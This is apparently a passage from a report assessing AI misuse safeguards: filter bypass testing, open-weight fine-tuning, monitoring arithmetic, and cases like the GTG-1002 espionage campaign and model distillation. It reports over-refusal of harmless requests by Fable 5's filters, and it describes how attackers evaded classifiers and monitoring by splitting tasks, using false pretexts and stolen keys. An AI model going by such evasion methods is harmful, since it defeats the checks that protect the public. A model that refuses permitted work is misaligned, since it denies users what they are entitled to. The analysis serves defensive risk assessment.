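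An answer can look harmless without the question, so the two separate filters could miss harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, replaced them with a single filter that reads the request and the answer together. This was harder to defeat but took 50% more computing power to run. They then put a filter that needs less computing power in front of it, so that the second filter checked only conversations the first had flagged as suspicious.

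In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a separate classifier, and the system combines its score with the classifier's.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk bypasses found | Running cost (first row = 100) | Real requests refused |
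|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then an expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a later version of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38 per cent. Anthropic measured the final system's refusals in December 2025 by running the filters on real conversations without letting them block anything.

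The probe and the classifier are also less likely to miss the same attacks than two ordinary classifiers are. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe and a classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours, and no universal one. This is a good result, but one bypass is too few to establish how much stronger the system has become. At the rate in the first row, testers would find about four on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, which makes their results harder to compare.

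The third system gives more reason for caution. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays people outside the company to find weaknesses, found no universal bypass for it. Experts outside the programme found one, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. If Anthropic had relied only on the bounty programme, it would have concluded that nobody could.

### Removing safeguards from open weights

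A downloaded model comes without its filters, and a little further training can undo its refusals. In AISI's tests, experts defeated the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the less well-defended hosted models.

A refusal rate is almost irrelevant to serious misuse of an open-weight model. A better test is worst-case fine-tuning, in which researchers train the model on harmful material, as an attacker might, and then measure what it can do. This test fits the standard Tse and colleagues propose for open releases.

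Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to withstand attack, because the model never learns that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data from which researchers had removed text about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but their general abilities did not suffer. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier attempts at tamper-resistant training.

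The material used in that attack was a realistic choice. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, the material came from papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk. The filter had removed a lot of harmless text, but the models kept most of their performance. A more precise filter might therefore reduce performance even less.

However, filtering only limits what the model knows. A user can still paste in a document that was filtered out or connect the model to a search engine. The experiment also measured proxy knowledge, not whether anyone could make a weapon, so an assessor can't directly infer from its result how many attacks filtering would prevent.

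Filtering has been less durable in models trained on DNA and proteins than in models trained on ordinary text. Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites a study that recovered some of the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses. GovAI concludes that filtering out publicly available data slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

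Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* says that harmful knowledge may persist in these models after data filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. In October 2026, AISI reached a similar conclusion about open-weight protein models, finding that filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

These findings concern different kinds of model and different attacks from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so they don't contradict it. But they do mean that a developer can't apply the result for a language model to a biology model. It has to test the model it intends to release by fine-tuning it.

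### What strict filters cost

A developer can make a filter catch more misuse by also blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin. This margin in the filter's settings is separate from any margin the developer adds to its risk estimate.

Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5 because the model has the hacking abilities of Mythos and, in the company's tests, could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. At launch in June 2026, requests that triggered a filter went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to the company figure reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

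The safeguards blocked some clearly harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" brought a reply from the weaker model instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

The 5 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent in Anthropic's January paper. The first is a share of sessions, which can contain many requests, and the second is a share of single requests. Fable 5's filters also cover hacking and attempts to copy the model's abilities, while the earlier ones covered only weapons of mass destruction.

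Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests when attackers are rare. Suppose ten requests in every million come from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest will also block about 500 harmless requests, so 98 per cent of its blocks are mistakes. A developer may still think this worthwhile if the ten requests could lead to many deaths, but it should account for the 500 blocked harmless requests when it estimates the model's benefits.

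Anthropic expected to relax its strictest settings. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 while it improved the classifier. It estimated that waiting for the improved version would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that in August the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, these changes cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

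Most of the gain went to patients, students and medical staff. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so vaccine researchers gained much less. Anthropic checked that the new, narrower classifier still generally caught harmful requests. The 85 per cent figure measures only how often users are interrupted, not whether the classifier is easier to bypass.

False refusals can also fall because the rules have changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity filters wrongly block 60 per cent fewer requests. This is partly because Anthropic now lets people use the model to find flaws in software, though not to write programs that exploit them. Someone comparing the two versions would need to know how much of the reduction came from better filtering and how much from the rule change.

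### What bypass tests cannot show

Testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal bypass, but this does not prove that none existed. If skilled people found universal bypasses at random, at an average rate of one every 10,000 hours, testers working for 1,000 hours would find none about 90 per cent of the time. At the same rate, the 1,000 attackers in the worked example would find two on average if they each spent 20 hours trying, a total of 20,000 hours.

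If testers find no universal bypasses in 1,000 hours, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that such bypasses turn up less often than about once every 330 hours. To rule out a rate of one every 10,000 hours with the same confidence, they would need to test for about 30,000 hours without finding any. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who work as the testers do.

Test results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic because attackers differ from testers. AISI's seven-hour figure is for an expert, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. Attackers may also lose their accounts while they experiment. But they don't have to satisfy the testers' scoring rules. A trained biologist who already knows most of the process may need only two answers, while Anthropic would not count a bypass as high-risk unless it worked on at least six questions. State agencies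 and criminal groups may also have more money and time than a bounty programme pays for.

Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards may still be unable to do harm. AISI warns that its measure of compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could understand it. A developer that counted every compliant answer as a step towards an attack would overestimate the risk.

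Tests on recorded attacks have a different weakness, which is that new attackers would adapt to the current filter. One of Anthropic's probes let through only about 1.4 per cent of the attack conversations in the company's collection, but the people who wrote those attacks were trying to defeat earlier filters. Cunningham and colleagues also note that their scoring method may understate how often attacks succeed.

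### How much credit safeguards deserve

None of these tests directly measures the share of serious attempts that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk bypass in 198,000 attempts, but the share of attackers who succeed could be higher because each attacker can try many times. The testers made more than 100 attempts an hour, and a determined attacker could make thousands.

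Working time gives a more useful figure. One bypass in 1,736 hours implies that an attacker as skilled as Anthropic's testers would have about a 4.5 per cent chance of finding one in 80 hours. The filters would then stop about 95 per cent of such attackers, the same share as in the worked example. But this estimate rests on a single bypass, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 77 to 99.9 per cent. If the filters stopped only 77 per cent, the expected harm in the example would be more than four times as high.

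That calculation also applies only to the subject Anthropic tested. The example concerns cyberattacks, so the developer would need a test on hacking, and experience with other models suggests that the result could be much worse. The developer would also have to assume that attackers don't share what they find. Suppose a universal bypass circulates for one month before the developer repairs it, and everyone who attacks in that month uses it. About 83 people get past the safeguards that month and 46 in the rest of the year, for a total of 129 instead of 50. If monitoring still stops 60 per cent of them, expected harm rises from $400 million to just over $1 billion.

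How quickly developers fix a bypass matters as much as the initial test. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how serious a cybersecurity bypass is. The score depends on how much the bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing scores zero, regardless of the other factors. Assessors can raise the final score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

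One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This scoring measures marginal risk against a baseline that rises over time, but here it helps engineers decide what to repair first.

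The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers and outside researchers have only begun to explore structured ways to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. These estimates have to account for each safeguard, how the safeguards work together and how secure the surrounding computer systems are.

For a hosted model, the evidence supports counting on safeguards for substantial protection against novices and people who give up quickly, if testers have attacked the complete system on the relevant subject. It supports counting on much less protection against skilled groups that can keep trying for months. The developer should lower its estimate of the protection when someone finds a new bypass, and raise it again only after testing the repair.

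A risk assessment for an open-weight release should give no credit for filters and very little for trained refusals. It should start from the worked example's case without safeguards or monitoring, where expected harm was $20 billion a year. The developer can lower that figure only to the extent that worst-case fine-tuning fails to give the model the dangerous ability.

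## How much misuse monitoring catches after release

Some misuse gets past the filters that block requests, and developers rely on monitoring to find the people behind it. In the worked example, monitoring stopped 60 per cent of the attackers who got past the safeguards. Developers have published dozens of cases of misuse they caught, but these can't confirm a figure like 60 per cent because nobody knows how many people they missed.

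Ziosi and colleagues treat monitoring mainly as a way to detect and escalate problems, not to reduce risk directly, because a flag has no effect until someone acts on it.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how a team at the company investigates misuse of Claude. The team's usual steps, in order, are to detect suspicious activity, investigate what the user was doing, identify the user if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve its defences. Its leads come from automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources.

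Each step of monitoring can miss misuse. Automated checks, for example, score each conversation with a hosted model and flag those that resemble known abuse. If an extortion gang writing ransomware says it is building backup software that encrypts files, its requests may look too ordinary to flag.

The developer can also review an account over weeks, looking at how fast requests arrive and how they fit together. This can expose a plan that no single conversation reveals, but not if the gang opens a new account for each part of the work.

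A human investigator then reads the flagged material. A thief may send the same requests as a security tester hired by the target, and the investigator can't see whether a contract exists. Investigators also have time to read only a tiny fraction of what users write.

If the investigators conclude that the user is a criminal, the developer closes the accounts it has linked to the gang, but the gang keeps any account they didn't find. The developer can also warn other companies, the police and any victims it can identify, though the police may be unable to reach a gang abroad.

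### The arithmetic of rare misuse

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's alerts are false alarms, and each one takes time to review. Suppose people hold 1 billion conversations with a model in a month, and 100 of them are malicious. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and about 1 million false ones, so roughly one alert in 10,500 would be real. If reviewers spent two minutes on each alert, the developer would need more than 200 of them working full time.

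A developer can reduce that number by running a second, more careful check on every flag. For example, this check might pass on 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. Alternatively, the developer can select accounts by their number of flags. For example, investigators might open only accounts with at least three flags, in a case where each account holds 20 conversations and the 100 malicious ones come from five accounts.

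| What investigators look at | False alarms | Real cases found | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged conversation | About 1 million conversations | 95 of 100 conversations | 1 in 10,500 |
| Flags that pass a second check | About 10,000 conversations | About 86 of 100 conversations | 1 in 118 |
| Accounts with three or more flags | About 56 accounts | All 5 accounts | 1 in 12 |

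Reviewing accounts works best here, but the last row is calculated as if false alarms fell at random. In practice they would fall repeatedly on virologists and security testers, so many more than 56 innocent accounts would reach three flags.

Attackers can also adapt. If the five attackers spread their work over 100 accounts, with one malicious conversation in each, almost none of those accounts would reach three flags. If they stayed on five accounts but disguised the work so well that the monitor flagged only 5 per cent of their conversations, each account would have about an 8 per cent chance of reaching three flags.

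### What developers have reported

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases, including scams, covert political influence and hacking. Four probably originated in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking.

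Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Monitoring worked well against some of the propaganda operations. Anthropic may see an influence campaign while people are still writing the posts, before the point at which a social network usually sees it, when the posts are circulating. The company banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which had drawn little response from real readers.

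Hackers left much less time to react. People whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even an immediate flag would have been too late if an investigator had not reviewed it until the next morning. Another attacker, apparently working alone, spent a month targeting European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

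A slow project gives a developer more chances to notice it, but it can still go on for a long time. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had restricted the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models had given only limited help.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

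In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes the misuse case that outsiders have examined most closely. Anthropic had noticed the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

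Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of its targets. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to map internal networks, test stolen passwords and sort stolen data by its value as intelligence. They also appear to have given other teams lasting access. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' systems.

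To get Claude's help, the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking a password, that each looked legitimate alone. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in.

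Anthropic eventually detected this activity because of its volume and persistence. Over the next ten days, it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for part of that time. Anthropic did not give the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group went unnoticed. The company later improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on tools to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

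Critics disputed how new the attacks were and how much of the work the AI had done. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers' techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt".

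The report also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can use to check for the same intruder. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders could not tell without them whether they had been victims too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also said that people had built the attack software, which was the hardest part, and estimated that the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

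Most of these objections are about uplift. If ordinary hacking tools could have done nearly as much, Claude added less harm than Anthropic's account suggests. But monitoring did not stop the group before it had broken into several organisations.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built its own, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. If she is right, the case is a poor guide to how often monitoring catches a group that wants to hide.

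### What a developer cannot see

Like GTG-1002, other users have split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, and better classifiers can only partly prevent this. A team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the project's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Before the company banned the accounts, the team had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that work without Claude.

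The harm may also lie outside the conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play because neither the false advertising nor the charges for messages appeared in it.

When people use several companies' models, each company sees only part of what they are doing. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". Companies can piece together some of this activity by sharing what they find, but usually only after one of them has become suspicious.

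Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator can't read past conversations to look for patterns of misuse.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid the scientists' conversations by using a service that retained no data, and it used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days,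 and the scientists continued to use Claude through partners that kept no data. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could help produce a vaccine.

A developer also sees less when a cloud company hosts its model on the cloud company's own machines. The conversations may never reach the developer, which then depends on the host to look for misuse and report it. A stolen access key creates a similar problem on the developer's own service, because the thief's requests arrive under the customer's name. The lone attacker who targeted political parties used stolen keys for the whole month and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners.

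Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models after downloading them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential safeguard for biological models because it determines whether later safeguards can be enforced. People can also combine open-weight models with hosted ones. One user in China, who built software for choosing which radars and air defences to attack, ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban the Claude account, but the user could still run the other model.

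### Privacy and wider monitoring

Developers could close some of these gaps by keeping more conversations for longer and having staff read more of them. As the base-rate example shows, nearly everything the staff read would be harmless.

Those conversations can be very sensitive. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. The requests included working passwords for several large companies and surveillance data tracking one person across hundreds of cameras. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model and had no reason to expect that another company might examine their requests.

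A monitoring system built to find weapons makers could also search for political opponents. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety techniques, finds that controls applied while a model is running are easy to modify and take only low to moderate expertise, whereas removing a subject from the training data takes enormous resources. The paper is about controlling what a model can tell people, but a similar worry applies to monitoring. Once a company can sort everyone's conversations by subject, a government could redirect the system just by giving the company a new list of subjects.

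Supporters of wider monitoring can reply that staff don't need to know who wrote most of what they examine. A model could summarise each conversation and leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. Investigators would look for patterns in the summaries and read an original conversation only when they had strong grounds to suspect serious harm. When Anthropic published its biological cases, it similarly left out the institutions, countries and most technical details because naming the scientists could have put them in danger.

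Summaries would greatly reduce how much private text strangers read, but they would not make monitoring anonymous. A summary that mentions a small-town mayor with a rare illness could identify the mayor without giving a name. The developer also has to keep each summary linked to its account to be able to ban anyone. And a summary that leaves out the wrong detail could hide misuse.

The privacy objection is weaker when only a few customers need a dangerous ability. Anthropic argues that offering advanced biological help safely requires retaining some data and checking who the user is. A developer could do both for a laboratory that wants help altering viruses, without keeping more of everyone else's conversations.

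### How to measure what monitoring misses

Threat reports count only the misuse that developers detected, so they can't show what share monitoring catches. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking during the year it studied. That would be 92 per cent of the accounts that broke those rules if there were 900 of them, but 10 per cent if there were 8,320. A rise in bans the following year could mean better detection or more misuse.

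The published cases are unrepresentative even of the misuse that developers find. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and cautions that they "aren't typical misuse". It also says that people who openly state a harmful purpose often aren't very sophisticated, while skilled people can make their work look beneficial. Detected cases may therefore make attackers look more careless than they are.

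Finding no cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period. The models' stronger safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had little time to try models that were new or restricted, or monitoring may have missed some cases.

A developer could measure detection more directly by hiring people to misuse the live service. The testers would have to include experts as well as novices, and some people who had already beaten the filters. They would run mock campaigns against fake targets without telling the developer's investigators, and record how many campaigns the developer stopped and how far each had got. If it stopped 60 out of 100 in time, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70 per cent. Clymer and colleagues use part of this idea in their safety case, which measures how long bans would delay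 a red team.

Misuse is too rare for developers to reliably find what a monitor missed by checking a random sample of unflagged conversations. If 100 in a billion conversations were malicious, a sample of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, and less after excluding those the monitor had caught. Reviewers would have to focus on accounts where misuse is more likely. Anthropic did something similar when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with possible harmful uses. A search like this could reveal some of what a monitor had missed if the developer recorded which harmful projects the monitor had already flagged.

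Police, journalists and victims also find misuse independently. Anthropic learned from an outside investigation group that a Russian operator was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. If outsiders traced 20 criminal operations to a model in a year, and the developer had already caught 10 of them, that would suggest monitoring catches about half. If the developer had caught 80 operations altogether, the estimated total, including operations nobody detected, would be about 160.

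Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by checking how many animals they catch twice. The method assumes that an operation caught by one party is no more likely to be caught by the other. But large, careless operations are easier for everyone to find, so the true share would probably be below half. Outside researchers would need the developer's records to make the comparison, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their monitoring.

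## Whether customers and deployers keep to the conditions of use

Monitoring would matter less if all customers followed the rules they accept at sign-up. Most probably do, but some breaches reported in 2026 were very large. Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models. A few people in a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model on the day it was announced.

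### The rules and who checks them

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers make these policies legally binding by including them in their terms of service or in a model's copyright licence. A business that builds on the model may also sign a contract that adds further duties. A clinic, for example, might have to train its staff, keep its logins private and apply the developer's rules to anyone else who uses its system.

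| Condition | Who checks that people comply | What usually follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, through filters and monitoring | A blocked request or a closed account |
| Contract with a deployer | Mainly the deployer, which supervises its own staff and users | Loss of access, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Open-weight licence | Nobody routinely | A lawsuit, if the developer hears of the breach and can find the user |
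| Regional ban | The developer, from account, payment and connection data | A closed account |
| Identity check | The developer or a company it hires | No access, or a closed account |
| Vetted access | The developer at the start, then mostly the customer | Loss of access |

The usual penalty for breaking a hosted model's conditions of use is losing the account. That is serious for a hospital whose staff rely on the model every day, but not for a criminal who can open another account in ten minutes.

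Developers don't check every user's identity. Anthropic can require an identity check when an account shows signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Users who show no such signs may never be checked. Without checks on everyone, developers are also limited in the rules they can apply. When a US government order in June 2026 made access depend on nationality, Anthropic could not apply it user by user.

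### Vetted access

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so they could find and repair flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the announcement doesn't list these requirements or explain who checks compliance afterwards.

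OpenAI has admitted many more organisations. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI added higher tiers for people who could give further proof that they defend computer systems. OpenAI also runs Daybreak. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

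Security companies such as Accenture can also use these models to protect their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the security company doesn't pass its access on to the customer. Safeguards "can include" identity checks, limits on what each test may cover, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. An assessor would need to know which of these are compulsory.

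Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord got around the restrictions on Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. They guessed where the model was online by using the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, together with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story later in April.

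Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems and that the group got in through a contractor's environment. This did not require any vetted partner to break a promise, so a developer that assessed only its customers would have missed the risk from its own suppliers.

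David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 5,000 people each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, at least one leak would be more than 99 per cent likely. With 50 people, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a leak to a chat group doesn't establish that.

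Both companies want to give access to far more people. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support, with priority for water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with few security staff. These organisations may need the help most but may find it hardest to control who uses their logins.

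### Copying through fraudulent accounts

The largest breaches with published figures involve distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow other companies to distill Claude without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies, including the original three.

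| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
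| SenseTime | | No figure (it bought recorded exchanges from data vendors) |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so the sum is not a yearly total or a measure of growth. In a letter to two US senators, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between April and June. Its later count, for an overlapping period, was 151 million. Alibaba may have increased its use sharply, or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

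All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. US agencies have since supported the general claim. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a joint report in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. The agencies alleged that these companies had made millions of requests to leading American models since at least late 2024. According to Just Security, OpenAI had earlier told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. These accounts make it much more likely that the campaigns happened, but they don't confirm Anthropic's totals.

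Bans slowed the copying but did not end it. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second. At the peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot was harder to spot. It forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, as an ordinary customer might.

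Copying a model through distillation can create misuse risks that belong in a release assessment, even if the person copying it only wants to save money. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects. The copy does not inherit Claude's safeguards. If the company that made the copy publishes its weights, anyone can get some of the hosted model's abilities.

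Anthropic alleges that Z.AI tried to copy hacking abilities from American models before it released its open-weight model GLM-5.3. By Anthropic's account, Z.AI first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Anthropic's terms applied equally to both Claude models, so they can't explain why Z.AI gave up on one and continued with the other. Nobody outside these companies has shown how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from copying.

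Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which only vetted customers could use. Vetting may therefore work better against mass fraud than against a single leak, though Anthropic could have missed an attempt.

The law adds little deterrence beyond the threat of a ban. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation in June 2026. A developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would be suing a foreign company that had signed up under false names.

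### Use from barred regions

Many people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve buy access from resellers, who send the buyers' requests through computers elsewhere. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

In another case, a single account served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour using Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The research aimed to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters allowed the request. Anthropic connected the account to a group it had already banned.

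A regional ban can still be useful after it has failed to keep someone out. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins for what they described as mostly medical purposes. Anthropic's biological filters let most of this work through by design, because the company can't reliably tell a good purpose from a bad one in such research. Anthropic closed their accounts for breaking the regional rules, which didn't require it to prove their intent.

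Identity checks don't stop someone with a stolen access key, because the key's owner could have passed them. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic gave no total for the people who use Claude from barred countries, so these cases don't show how common such use is.

### Open-weight licences and public disclosure

A licence for an open-weight model can prohibit the same uses as the terms of a hosted service, but developers of open-weight models tend to set fewer restrictions. *PRISM* (2024) compared usage policies and found that closed models had more restrictions on average in most categories of harm. It also describes enforcement as difficult and suggests that developers of open models may rely on users to police themselves.

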